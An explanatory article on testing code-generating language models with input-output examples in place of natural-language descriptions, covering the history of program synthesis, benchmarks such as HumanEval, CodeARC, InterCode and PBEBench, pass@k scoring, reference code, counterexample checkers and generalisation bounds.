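# Testing code-generating language models with input-output examples instead of natural-language descriptions

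## Describing a function by examples instead of words

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for scoring language models, and most describe each task in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the best known, HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. Each prompt contains a signature (the line that gives a function's name and parameters) and a docstring, a short comment on what the function should do. In `incr_list`, one of the easiest problems, the docstring is an instruction to return a list with every element increased by 1, followed by two worked examples, the first turning [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the rest of the function, and a script runs it on unit tests, which compare its output with the correct output for particular inputs. The code must pass all the tests for a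 problem, of which there are 7.7 on average.

Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, built a larger and plainer set called Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP. It has 974 entry-level tasks, usually one sentence long, and the model sees three tests along with the sentence. One task asks whether a number is one less than twice its own reverse. (73 qualifies, since its reverse is 37 and twice 37 is 74.) Take the sentence away, give the function a name that carries no hint, and this is what remains:

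```
Puzzle(70) = false
Puzzle(23) = false
Puzzle(73) = true
```

Most people would now guess "greater than 70", or some similar threshold. That guess passes all three tests and is wrong.

Some researchers deliberately give models examples of a function instead of a description in words. *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark in which the first prompt consists of an instruction that the requirement comes as examples, the examples themselves, and a C# function signature. Every function in the benchmark is named `Puzzle`.

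### What counts as a solution

An input-output example is one input to a function together with the output the function gives for it. Programming by example, or inductive program synthesis, is the task of producing a program from such examples alone. Behind the examples stands a target function $f$, which the model never sees. In a benchmark, a hidden program, the reference code, defines $f$ and supplies the correct outputs. The model receives pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ with $y_i = f(x_i)$, and has to return a program $p$ such that

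$$p(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for all } i,$$

and such that $p$ also agrees with $f$ on inputs that were not among the examples. A program that meets the displayed condition is a consistent program.

Consistency alone is weak evidence that a program computes the target function. In one case from Fu and colleagues, the target function adds 17 to an integer and the examples are 17 → 34, 35 → 52 and −21 → −4. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, answered with three `if` statements, one for each example, and a last line returning 0 for everything else. The program is consistent with the examples but wrong on every other integer except −17, where 0 is correct. This is input matching, in which the model writes one branch per example instead of a general rule.

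Unseen inputs are therefore the main test of a program, and researchers differ on how much agreement with the target function to require there. In practice, under any of their definitions, a program counts as correct if no one has found a disagreement. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, require the right outputs on held-out tests, examples that the model never sees and that are used only for scoring. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeARC*, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, require agreement with the target function on every possible input. Whether two arbitrary programs agree everywhere is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in all cases, so Wei and colleagues use software that searches for a disagreement. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, define a program's error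 as the probability that it disagrees with the target function on an input drawn from a stated distribution.

### Why the examples never settle the answer

Fu and colleagues explain their method with the small task of checking whether the third of three integers from 0 to 20 equals the sum of the first two. The model starts with three examples: (1, 2, 3) = true, (10, 5, 2) = false and (5, 2, 3) = false. At least three other simple rules also fit these examples.

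| Rule | (1, 2, 3) | (10, 5, 2) | (5, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 5) | Inputs where it differs from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third equals sum of first two (target) | true | false | false | false | 0 |
| First two sum to at most the third | true | false | false | true | 1,540 |
| Strictly increasing | true | false | false | true | 1,381 |
| First number is 1 | true | false | false | true | 632 |

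A model that returned any of these would have matched every example it was given. The extra column shows that one well-chosen example, (1, 2, 5) = false, rules out all three rivals. It doesn't rule out "the three numbers are consecutive", though, and an example that did would still leave other rivals.

There are 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 possible triples, and a yes/no function can give either answer on each, so there are $2^{9261}$ possible functions. Three examples fix three of the answers and leave $2^{9258}$ functions, a number with 2,787 digits. Each further example halves the count, so narrowing it to one function takes all 9,261 examples. If the inputs have no upper limit, no finite list is enough because, as Chan and Cotterell note, infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and differ elsewhere.

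The input-matching program is also among the survivors. It returns true only for (1, 2, 3), but it differs from the target function on just 230 triples, far fewer than any of the sensible-looking rules in the table, because the target function is false on 9,030 of the 9,261 triples. Being right on most random inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the rule.

The reason to prefer "equals the sum" over a list of special cases has to come from outside the examples. Chan and Cotterell describe it as a program prior, meaning how probable a learner considers each program before seeing further examples. Examples rule out inconsistent programs, and the choice among the rest depends only on the prior. People have such a prior too, which is why "equals the sum" looks natural and "equals the sum unless the first number is 17" does not. A model's score on this kind of task therefore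 depends partly on how closely its prior matches the habits of whoever wrote the target functions.

### From LISP to spreadsheets to Python

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Early program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a statement of what they should do, began with complete logical specifications. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) recounts that writing the specification often proved as hard as writing the program. Examples offered a way around this difficulty. *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (Summers, 1977) described THESYS, a system that built recursive LISP programs. It worked out the computation behind each example, then the conditions that separate one case from another, and then a set of recurrence relations (equations that define a result through earlier ones) that it could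 turn into a program.

The idea reached ordinary users through Excel. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied help forums where spreadsheet users asked experts for formulas, and found that they mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user needed to extract phone numbers from messy text. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a row without a bracket. The second found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right, which failed on a row where a name contained a hyphen. The third searched for the pattern ???-???-????, where each question mark could be any character, and this satisfied the user. A stricter program that required digits might have given identical results on that spreadsheet, so the user had no reason to prefer either one,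 but a benchmark that requires agreement on every input would treat them as different functions.

Gulwani's system, FlashFill, did the expert's job. It typically needed one to four rounds of examples, and each round took less than a tenth of a second on average. Microsoft put it into Excel 2013. In a 2015 review of the field, Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described it as a first mass-market product.

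That speed came from a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for one kind of task. FlashFill's language could extract and join pieces of text, using restricted patterns, conditions and loops, but could do little else. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so searching a full language like C++ soon becomes impractical. Even in a small language, many programs can fit the same examples. In *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) extended FlashFill to look things up in tables and found that typically around $10^{20}$ programs were consistent with the examples for a task. Their system stored all of them in compressed form and ranked simpler and more general programs first.

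In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) separate the problem of finding programs consistent with the examples from the problem of choosing which one to return. Restricting the programming language makes both easier. For instance, if the language has no `if` statement, every input goes through the same steps, so nobody can write a program that checks for each example input and returns its listed output.

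DeepCoder was an early attempt to use a neural network to speed up the search for a program that fits the examples. Its language had 34 building blocks for handling lists of integers, such as "sort" and "multiply by 4". One program kept the negative numbers in a list, multiplied them by 4 and sorted them in descending order. Its outputs are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order, so they reveal much of what the program does. The network learned to use such clues to estimate how likely each building block was to occur in the program, and a conventional search then tried the most likely ones first. This made the search about ten times faster than strong methods without the network.

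In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) trained a network to write the program itself, piece by piece, in a text-editing language like FlashFill's. They trained it on randomly generated programs, because only a few hundred real tasks existed, and tested it on 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. The network saw four examples of each task and had to get six further outputs exactly right. It succeeded on 92% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the best earlier neural system. The hand-built FlashFill algorithm did about as well on clean examples, but when the examples contained simulated typing errors, it succeeded on only 6% of the tasks, while the network still succeeded on 80%.

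General code models then removed the restriction on the language. The models that Chen and colleagues and Austin and colleagues tested in 2021 wrote ordinary Python, but from English descriptions. Li and Ellis asked whether such models could also work from examples alone. If they can, a model given NY → New York and CA → California can write a Python program that contains all the state names, including those the user never listed. Rules for cutting and joining text cannot do this. But Python also lets a program include any special case. FlashFill's designers had ruled out most unwanted programs in advance, whereas a model writing Python has to rely on the prior it learned in training to avoid them.

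### Scoring with pass@k

A language model usually generates code with some randomness, so ten requests may bring ten different programs. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs is correct. Generating exactly $k$ programs and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$ for each problem (200 in their case), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

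$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all problems. The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ programs out of $n$, and the numerator counts the ways to pick only wrong ones. What remains, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, is the share of $k$-sized draws that contain at least one success.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 2 are correct. For $k = 5$ there are 252 possible draws, and 56 contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. For $k = 1$ the formula reduces to the plain success rate, 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from that rate, as $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 0.67$, gives results that are too low on average.

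The score depends heavily on $k$. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Researchers still use the estimator, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in several programming languages.

A high $k$ needs more caution when examples replace descriptions. If a model picks evenly among the four rules for the three integers, and 50 of its 200 programs are right, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@10 is about 0.95, even though it picks the right rule no more often than the others. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting someone who already knows the unit tests choose the best of the $k$ programs. A user with only the original three examples can't make that choice, because programs for all four rules pass them.

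### Why researchers test this way

The oldest motive is that some people, such as spreadsheet users, can show what they want but can't put it into words or code. Chan and Cotterell add the example of a linguist who knows how sentences in a native language should be divided into parts but can't program a tool to divide them. These users' needs are a good reason to build systems that work from examples, but a weaker reason to trust a particular benchmark. The target functions in Fu and colleagues' set and in CodeARC come from programming exercises and games, and may have little in common with the functions such users need.

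Reverse engineering resembles the tests more closely. Someone who has a program's executable but not its source code can run it on inputs and see the outputs, and may want to write new code that behaves identically. Wei and colleagues modelled CodeARC on this situation. Some benchmarks also supply new examples after a failed attempt, because someone with the executable can always run it again to get more.

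Models may also have memorised solutions to well-known exercises, which are all over the public web. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand for this reason. Wei and colleagues argue that a description can prompt a model to recall a solution it saw in training, and that examples alone test reasoning more strictly. The argument is sound up to a point, but CodeARC takes its functions from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a collection of competition problems, so the solutions may well have been in the training data. A model that recognises a palindrome check from its outputs can still write it from memory. Wei and colleagues also ran the benchmark with the original function names and again with a neutral name that gives no hints, and found that the names affected the results.

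Li and Ellis ask more broadly whether models can infer a general rule from a few cases at all. They suggest that a model relies too heavily on the wording of a description if it writes good code from the description but fails when it has only examples.

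## What language models do with one fixed set of examples

The simplest way to test a language model on programming by example is to show it every example at once, collect a batch of programs, and see whether one of them works. Li and Ellis follow this protocol, which has five steps:

1. Put the examples into a prompt. For list tasks, their prompt is an instruction to implement a function called `solve_puzzle`, followed by lines of the form `assert solve_puzzle(input) == output`.
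2. Sample $K$ programs from the model, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run each program on the shown examples and discard it if it gets any of them wrong.
4. Pick one of the surviving programs at random and return it.
5. Run the returned program on the held-out tests. The task counts as solved only if every output is right.

On the list tasks the model saw 10 examples and the returned program had to pass 54 held-out tests.

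A large $K$ is less suspect here than in pass@k, because step 3 uses only examples that the user already has. Sampling 500 programs takes time, but it doesn't leak any answers. The weak point is step 4, because the examples give no reason to choose one surviving program over another.

### Fine-tuning on invented tasks

Li and Ellis tried the protocol on three kinds of task. In the list tasks, a program turns one list of numbers into another. In the text-editing tasks, it does spreadsheet chores of the kind FlashFill handles, such as reformatting dates. In the drawing tasks, the model is given a picture and has to write a program that draws it in LOGO, a language for steering a simulated pen over a canvas. Their model accepted only text, so they divided each picture into a 32 × 32 grid and replaced each cell with a digit from 0 to 9 that showed how much black it contained. A drawing task has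 one example and no input, so it tests whether a model can find any program that fits, but not whether the program generalises.

Models straight from pretraining did poorly. Fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a narrower kind of data, required a large collection of programs paired with good examples. None existed, so Li and Ellis made one. They started from a small set of real problems (50 for lists, 40 for text, 200 for drawings) and prompted a code model to write similar programs, along with inputs to run them on. They then ran each program in the Python interpreter, which ensured that the outputs were correct for that program, however odd it was. This gave 10,000 invented tasks each for lists and text and 32,000 for drawings. They fine-tuned versions of DeepSeekCoder, an open code model, on this data to predict each program from its inputs and outputs.

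The tuned model beat both GPT-4 and the best earlier search methods on the list tasks, and it solved 90% of the drawing tasks. The larger tuned model, with 33 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 82% of a hard set of text-editing tasks from Microsoft. FlashFill, run in Excel, solved 33% of the same tasks.

However, the tuned model almost never wrote a correct program on the first try. It needed tens or hundreds of samples per task, which took a few minutes on Li and Ellis's graphics processor, while FlashFill takes a fraction of a second. Li and Ellis suggest that a language model's tendency to make things up, usually a fault, may help here, because varied guesses are more likely to include a correct program and the filter removes most of the wrong ones.

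### When the right program is there and the wrong one comes back

The returned program was correct for 82% of the tasks, while the samples included a correct program for 88%. A correct program always passes the filter, so in the 6% of tasks that make up the difference, at least one wrong program also passed and the random selection returned a wrong one.

More sampling does not fix this. Suppose that on some task a share $a$ of the model's programs are correct, and another share $b$ fit the shown examples but fail elsewhere. The chance that the protocol returns a correct program is

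$$\left(1 - (1 - a - b)^K\right) \cdot \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The first factor is the chance that anything survives the filter, and it approaches 1 as $K$ grows. The second is the share of survivors that are correct, and $K$ has no effect on it. With $a$ and $b$ both at 1%:

| Programs sampled | Chance that a correct one is among them | Chance that a correct one comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
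| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

So the two numbers can differ widely, and a paper that reports only the larger one overstates what a user would get. The paper on FlashFill++, a hand-built successor to FlashFill, reports only the larger number, which was close to 100% on these text tasks. The fair comparison is therefore with the tuned model's larger number, 88%, which is still lower.

One way to choose better is to look at the inputs the user wants to process. Someone who fills in two rows of a spreadsheet by hand usually has more rows below that still need filling in. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, run the surviving programs on those rows and group the programs that give the same outputs on all of them. While more than one group remains, their system takes a row on which the groups disagree, has a language model pick the most plausible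 of the proposed outputs, and drops every group that produced a different one.

Each such question requires a call to the model, so the order of questions affects how many calls are needed. If eight groups split four against four on a row, either answer removes four of them, but if they split seven against one, the answer may remove only one. The system always picks the row that guarantees removing the most groups. Lee and colleagues report that the method nearly tripled accuracy in the most favourable case across four sets of tasks. However, it can only choose among programs that the model has already written. They also found that strong models tend to write much the same program when sampled repeatedly, so they first prompt the model for a list of different algorithms and then have it turn each one into code.

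### What made a task hard

For older systems, it was fairly clear which tasks would be hard. Searches that try programs in order of length succeed when the answer is short, and FlashFill succeeds when its language can express the answer. Li and Ellis looked for a similar way to predict difficulty for their tuned models. They compared how much sampling each task needed with three possible predictors: the target program's length, its improbability under the distribution that generated the training data, and its improbability under the tuned model given the examples. They measured improbability as a description length, which for the tuned model is $-\log q(p \mid X, Y)$, where $p$ is the program, $X$ the inputs and $Y$ the outputs.

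The last one predicted best, and program length did badly. The positive result is not very informative, because a model that writes a certain program with probability $q$ needs $1/q$ samples on average to produce it, so a link between that probability and the number of samples needed is nearly built in. The negative result is more informative. If the tuned model had ignored the examples and simply written typical training programs, it would have found the typical ones easy and the unusual ones hard. That didn't happen, so the model was using the examples. As Li and Ellis acknowledge, it is still not known why some sets of examples led it to the right program and others didn't.

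### Tasks unlike the training data

The good scores also depended on training tasks resembling the test tasks. A smaller tuned model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 76% of the Microsoft text tasks when Li and Ellis built its training data from other tasks in the same collection. It solved 59% when they built the data from SyGuS, an easier collection of text tasks. Scores also fell when Li and Ellis trained on short drawing programs and tested on long ones, and when they trained on one collection of list tasks and tested on another.

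They recovered part of the loss with a procedure they call adaptation. The model attempts the new tasks, for which it has no solutions, the programs that succeed become seeds for a new batch of invented training tasks, and the cycle repeats. This gained roughly 10 percentage points or more in each domain and roughly tripled the number of long drawings solved. But it only helped with drawings that resembled the few the model could already manage. It never produced a correct program for the others, although a model with suitable training could draw them.

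The gain on text tasks would probably be smaller still for a user who provides a handful of examples and no further feedback. Because some of these tasks came with very few examples, Li and Ellis used all the test cases, including the held-out ones, to decide which programs had succeeded and could serve as seeds. They have in mind users who can tell the system whether a program behaves correctly.

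### Chains of string replacements

Models may also have seen public task collections in training. Li and Ellis, for instance, tried ten tasks from an older list benchmark. Their tuned models solved all ten, but they note that many of the benchmark's problems were plausibly in the pretraining data. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating tasks at random. Its idea comes from historical linguistics, where researchers compare old and new forms of words to try to work out which sound changes happened and in what order.

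In PBEBench, the target function is a chain of find-and-replace rules, and the order of the rules matters. For example, applying a → b and then b → c to the string "cab" gives "cbb" and then "ccc". Applying the same rules in the opposite order gives "cac" and then "cbc". The model receives only the strings before and after the whole chain, and must return a list of Python `replace` calls that reproduces every output.

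A generator draws random strings of two to six letters and adds one rule at a time. For each rule, it picks a random replacement for a fragment of one to three letters that occurs in the current strings, so the rule has something to change. Difficulty depends on the number of rules, which turned out to matter most, and on how they interact. A rule "feeds" a later one if it creates text for the later rule to change, and "bleeds" it if it removes such text. The generator discards chains of rules until it has a reasonable balance of lengths and kinds of interaction.

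The easier version, PBEBench-Lite, has 1,008 tasks with two to five rules and five examples each. Models that write out long reasoning before answering did far better on it than models that don't. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3-32B, an open model that can work either way, which solved 1.8% of the tasks without reasoning and 41.9% with it under the same limit on output length. The best score with a single attempt was 72.4%, from GPT-5. The exact ranking of the models deserves little weight, because some of the non-reasoning models had room for only a very short answer and Naik and colleagues report two incompatible scores for OpenAI's o4-mini, 36.3% and 63.3%.

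The full version has 1,216 tasks with up to 20 rules and 50 examples each, and there is an additional set with 25 and 30 rules. Here is how the two strongest models did as the chains grew:

| Rules in the chain | gpt-oss-120b (32 samples) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 94% (1 sample) |
| 15 | about 50% | – |
| 20 | 5% | 44% (4 samples) |
| 25 | – | 14% (4 samples) |
| 30 | – | 5% (4 samples) |

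Naik and colleagues report that less than 5% of the hardest instances were solved. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so the lengths at which scores drop sharply have probably changed.

What exactly collapses is harder to say. In a side experiment, the models received the correct rules in the wrong order and only had to sort them. GPT-5 managed this in 99.7% of cases. Naik and colleagues conclude from the whole set of experiments that interactions between rules make the tasks difficult. For GPT-5 on short chains, though, finding the rules must have been the harder part, since it could order them almost perfectly. (Five rules have only 120 possible orders, so a patient model can simply try them all.)

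PBEBench also has no held-out tests. A task counts as solved when the chain reproduces the outputs that the model has already seen, so the score measures how often a model finds a program consistent with the examples, which is a weaker result than finding the target function. At least in the full version, a model can't handle each input separately, because 20 rules of at most three letters are too few to cover 50 strings one by one. But the models tended to return simpler chains than the originals, and nobody checked whether those chains would agree with the target function on new strings.

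A year later, part of the team returned to the benchmark in *REACOMP* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026). They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 32 attempts per task and allowed it more text per attempt. Its score rose from 62.5% to 93.8% on PBEBench-Lite, the easier version, and it reached 68.4% on the full version.

In their main experiment, they set up Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, as a coding agent that could write files, run them and react to the results over many steps. Working through the full benchmark one task at a time, it solved 24.9% of the tasks at a cost of about $224. They also had it study another model's attempts at about 100 tasks and write one general search program for all tasks of this kind. That program solved 74.7%, about three times as many, cost 85 cents to create and needed no language model afterwards. It was one of six such programs that the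 agent wrote in different runs and settings, so a typical run might do worse. Still, the result suggests that low scores on long chains reflect disorganised search more than a failure to understand what a chain of replacements does.

### Untuned models on tables and lists

Everyday data is ambiguous in ways that random strings are not. *PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025) tested models on tables, using tasks from earlier research on spreadsheet tools. The model sees one table before and after a change and must write a function that makes the same change to another table. GPT-4o scored 79.7% with no extra training and a single attempt. Foofah and Microsoft's Prose, two older systems that search through fixed sets of operations, scored 57.1% and 47.3%.

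The older systems did well on the kinds of tasks they were designed for. Prose scored 94.9% on the Prose tasks, compared with 30% for Foofah, but Foofah scored far higher than Prose on most of the others. GPT-4o's scores varied less across the sets of tasks. One task required converting language names to their standard two-letter codes, information that Foofah did not have. The best overall score, 86.3%, came from running Foofah first and using GPT-4o only when Foofah failed.

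These percentages aren't comparable with Li and Ellis's. Zhang and Park give partial credit for each correct cell, so a program that gets most of a table right earns most of the credit. Their basic prompt also contained the test inputs, but not the test outputs.

In one reported failure, the program had to collect the last entry of each row into a single line. The second column of the example happened to contain 1, 2, 3, 4, and the model's program used those numbers as positions in the output. It worked on the example but crashed on the test table, where the same column contained 2, 4, 6, 8, 9.

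In the other task, the program had to extract the year in which each of several authors died, and it converted "2-Dec-65" to 2065. Zhang and Park attribute this to a lack of common sense, since nobody has died in 2065. But the example shown to the model included "6-Nov-62" with the output 1962. Any simple rule that turns 65 into 2065 would also turn 62 into 2062, so running the program on the example would very probably have exposed the mistake. Sample-and-filter catches errors of this kind but not the misread column, because there the wrong program and the right one agree on everything the model was shown.

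Models without fine-tuning have also scored very low on DeepCoder tasks, where the target functions are short sequences of list operations. A typical function turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (August 2026), Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues gave 200 such tasks to three untuned open models. The prompt listed the available operations and included four worked examples, and the models could write each operation as ordinary Python.

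| Model | Program written in one go | Program written step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 7.5% | 10.0% |

In the step-by-step version, the model predicts what the list should look like after the next operation, writes code for that operation, and repeats. This method improved results for two of the models and slightly worsened them for the third.

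This doesn't show that language models in general can't do DeepCoder tasks, because all three models are small and date from 2024, and each wrote a single program per prompt with no randomness, so there was no set of candidates to filter. Li and Ellis's tuned models would also have scored very low with one program per task, since they hardly ever got a task right on the first try. Fine-tuning helped here too. After training on DeepCoder tasks, the Llama model solved 28% of them. Zenkner and colleagues then trained it to propose intermediate lists that its own code-writing half could reach, which raised its score to 34.5%, compared with 30.5% after the same amount of ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single training run on 200 tasks, so the 4-point difference may be partly luck.

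### Grids instead of code

The best-known test of inferring a rule from a few cases is ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. On the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

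Given these results, the low scores above are weak evidence of a lasting inability to generalise from examples. Most of those scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, many of them small. But ARC is a different task from code generation, because the solver returns a grid rather than code. Lee and colleagues use a one-dimensional version in which [0,0,1,0,0,0,1,0] becomes [0,0,1,1,1,1,1,0]. To answer a new case, a solver only has to fill the gap between the two 1s in that row. A program for the same task must also handle rows with three 1s, one, or none sensibly, and thorough held-out tests would include such rows. A model can therefore answer the ARC case correctly with a rule that would fail those tests. ARC scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 do when they must return code.

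### Wrong guesses that fit

With a fixed set of examples, a model gets no new evidence after it answers. It can sample more programs or think for longer, but if it favours a wrong rule that fits every example, the examples can't reveal the error. The score records the failure but doesn't show whether the model would have corrected its rule after seeing one more example.

Letting the model try again doesn't change this unless the second attempt comes with new information. Zhang and Park's system ran each of GPT-4o's programs on the example table and, if the result was wrong, showed the model the difference and requested a new version. In one variant, where a second copy of GPT-4o first listed what was wrong with the output, the score rose from 79.7% to 84.6%. This process wouldn't have fixed the program with the misread column, because its output on the example table was correct and so the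 system wouldn't have requested a revision. Only a table in which the numbers skipped could have shown the model that the second column wasn't a position.

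## Building a task and checking the answer

To show a model where its program goes wrong, a benchmark needs reference code and a checker. The reference code supplies the right output for inputs outside the prompt. The checker is software that searches for a counterexample (an input on which the model's code and the reference code give different outputs) and accepts the model's code if it finds none. Flaws in the reference code or the checker change the scores.

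### The parts of a task

Two datasets made for this kind of testing differ in programming language, size and sources. InterCode, by Fu and colleagues, has 172 tasks in C#, 148 from HumanEval and 24 from Code Hunt, a Microsoft game in which players reconstruct a hidden function from examples. (An unrelated benchmark for models that work in a command shell or a database is also called InterCode.) CodeARC, by Wei and colleagues, has 1,114 Python functions, with 905 from APPS, 131 from MBPP+ and 78 from HumanEval+. The last two are versions of MBPP and HumanEval with more thorough tests. CodeARC's functions average 9.5 lines, and the longest has 74.

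| | InterCode | CodeARC |
|---|---|---|
| Reference code | C#, mostly translated by hand from Python | Python, copied from the source benchmarks |
| Signature | In the prompt, with types | None, only sample calls |
| Function name | `Puzzle` | `solution`, or the original name in a second version |
| Permitted inputs | Hand-written limits for each task | Not stated |
| Initial examples | Five sets of ten, with random inputs | One set of ten, with inputs from GPT-4o |
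| Checker | Hidden examples, then Pex | Pynguin and Mokav |

Every output in a task comes from the reference code, so the examples can't reveal a bug in it. If Fu and colleagues had mistranslated a HumanEval solution, the examples would contain wrong outputs, the checker would compare programs' outputs against results with the same error, and a model that wrote the function correctly would fail.

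The reference code must also give the same output every time and not change its input. Tillmann (2016), in *Deep Dive into Pex*, a talk for people designing Code Hunt puzzles, warns against hidden functions that change an array they receive. The game runs the hidden function first and then passes the same array to the player's function, so if the hidden function sorts the array, the player's function receives the sorted version instead of the original.

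A C# signature narrows the task by giving the types of the function's arguments and output. For example, `bool Puzzle(int x, int y, int z)` takes three integers and returns true or false. A model working on CodeARC gets only calls and their outputs, so it has to infer the argument types. Types also affect how well the checker can compare outputs. Tillmann advises designers to avoid calculations with floating-point numbers, which represent most fractions only approximately. Two correct programs that add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in different orders can return 0.6 and 0.6000000000000001, which a strict comparison treats as different.

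A neutral function name helps little if the parameter names reveal what the function does. An argument called `radius`, for example, is nearly as good a hint as a function called `circle_area`.

Fu and colleagues consider the permitted inputs the main difference between InterCode and other coding benchmarks. They had experienced programmers set limits on the inputs for each task so that each example would be relevant and under 500 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Where inputs had a complicated structure, a range of values wasn't enough, so the team wrote special generators. For example, random strings would be useless for testing a function that takes correctly nested brackets.

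If the limits on inputs are too wide, the task tests behaviour that nobody cares about. In C#, adding 10 to one of the ten largest 32-bit integers wraps around to a negative number. The test `x + 10 < x` is therefore true for ten inputs out of 4.3 billion, and a program that always returns false is wrong on those ten. Tillmann advises excluding such inputs unless the designer wants to confuse people. Limits that are too narrow make different functions indistinguishable. If a task permits only lists with at most one element, sorting a list gives the same result as returning it unchanged. CodeARC's prompt instructs the model to handle all valid inputs but doesn't define "valid".

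Random initial examples often miss rare outputs. In the three-integer task, which checks whether the third integer equals the sum of the first two, the answer is "true" for only 231 of the 9,261 triples. About 78% of random sets of ten examples would contain no "true" at all, and a program that always returns false would fit them. Fu and colleagues drew five sets for each task, so one unlucky set affects only a fifth of the runs.

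GPT-4o's inputs are more targeted. One CodeARC function checks whether all elements of a list are distinct, and its ten examples include an empty list, lists of words and the numbers from 0 to 99. The function returns true for six of them and false for four, a balance that random lists would rarely produce. But each function has only one such set, which covers only the uses GPT-4o produced.

### Three steps, from cheap to expensive

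InterCode checks a program in this order:

1. Run it on the examples the model has seen. A wrong output or a crash ends the attempt, and so does a run of more than five seconds.
2. Run it on the hidden examples. The five initial sets contain up to 50 examples between them, so if the model has seen ten, up to 40 are left.
3. If the program passes all of those, have a search tool, Pex, look for a counterexample. If Pex finds none, the program counts as correct.

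Step 2 catches crude mistakes with little computation, but it is much less likely to catch mistakes that affect few inputs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes one random test with probability 0.99, and 50 independent ones with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61.

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Passes 10 tests | Passes 50 tests | Passes 256 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
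| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 77% |

The 2.5% row roughly corresponds to the program that always returns false in the three-integer task. That program would pass all 50 random tests more than a quarter of the time. For a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, a benchmark needs 299 random tests to bring the chance of passing them all below 5%.

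### When the tests also choose the program

These figures assume that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests. The assumption fails if a system writes thousands of programs and keeps one that passes, because with enough candidates a bad one will get through by luck. Chan and Cotterell give a bound that covers this case. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every program that passes all the tests satisfies

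$$\text{error} \le \frac{\ln(1/p_0) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

As before, the error is how often the program disagrees with the target function on inputs from a fixed distribution, and $N$ is the number of test inputs drawn independently from that distribution. The program has probability $p_0$ under the program prior, which must be fixed before anyone draws the tests, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the statement is false.

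The proof starts from the probability that a program with a given error passes all $N$ tests, which is $(1 - \text{error})^N$ and therefore at most $e^{-N \cdot \text{error}}$. For each program, we set a threshold of $\delta \cdot p_0$ for this probability. Setting $e^{-N \cdot \text{error}}$ equal to the threshold and solving for the error gives the right-hand side of the bound, so a program with a larger error passes all the tests with probability below its threshold. The prior probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so the thresholds add up to at most $\delta$, even if there are infinitely many programs.

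For a program to which the prior gives a probability of one in a million, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 256 tests, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 3.0, so the bound is their sum divided by 256, or about 6.6%. For a program fixed in advance, $p_0$ is effectively 1 and the bound drops to 1.2%. The other 5.4 percentage points come from having so many programs to choose from. The bound is higher for less probable programs, reaching 19% at $p_0 = 10^{-20}$. Chan and Cotterell used 64 test inputs in their main experiments, which gives the one-in-a-million program a bound of 26%. These are worst-case limits, and the real error is usually smaller.

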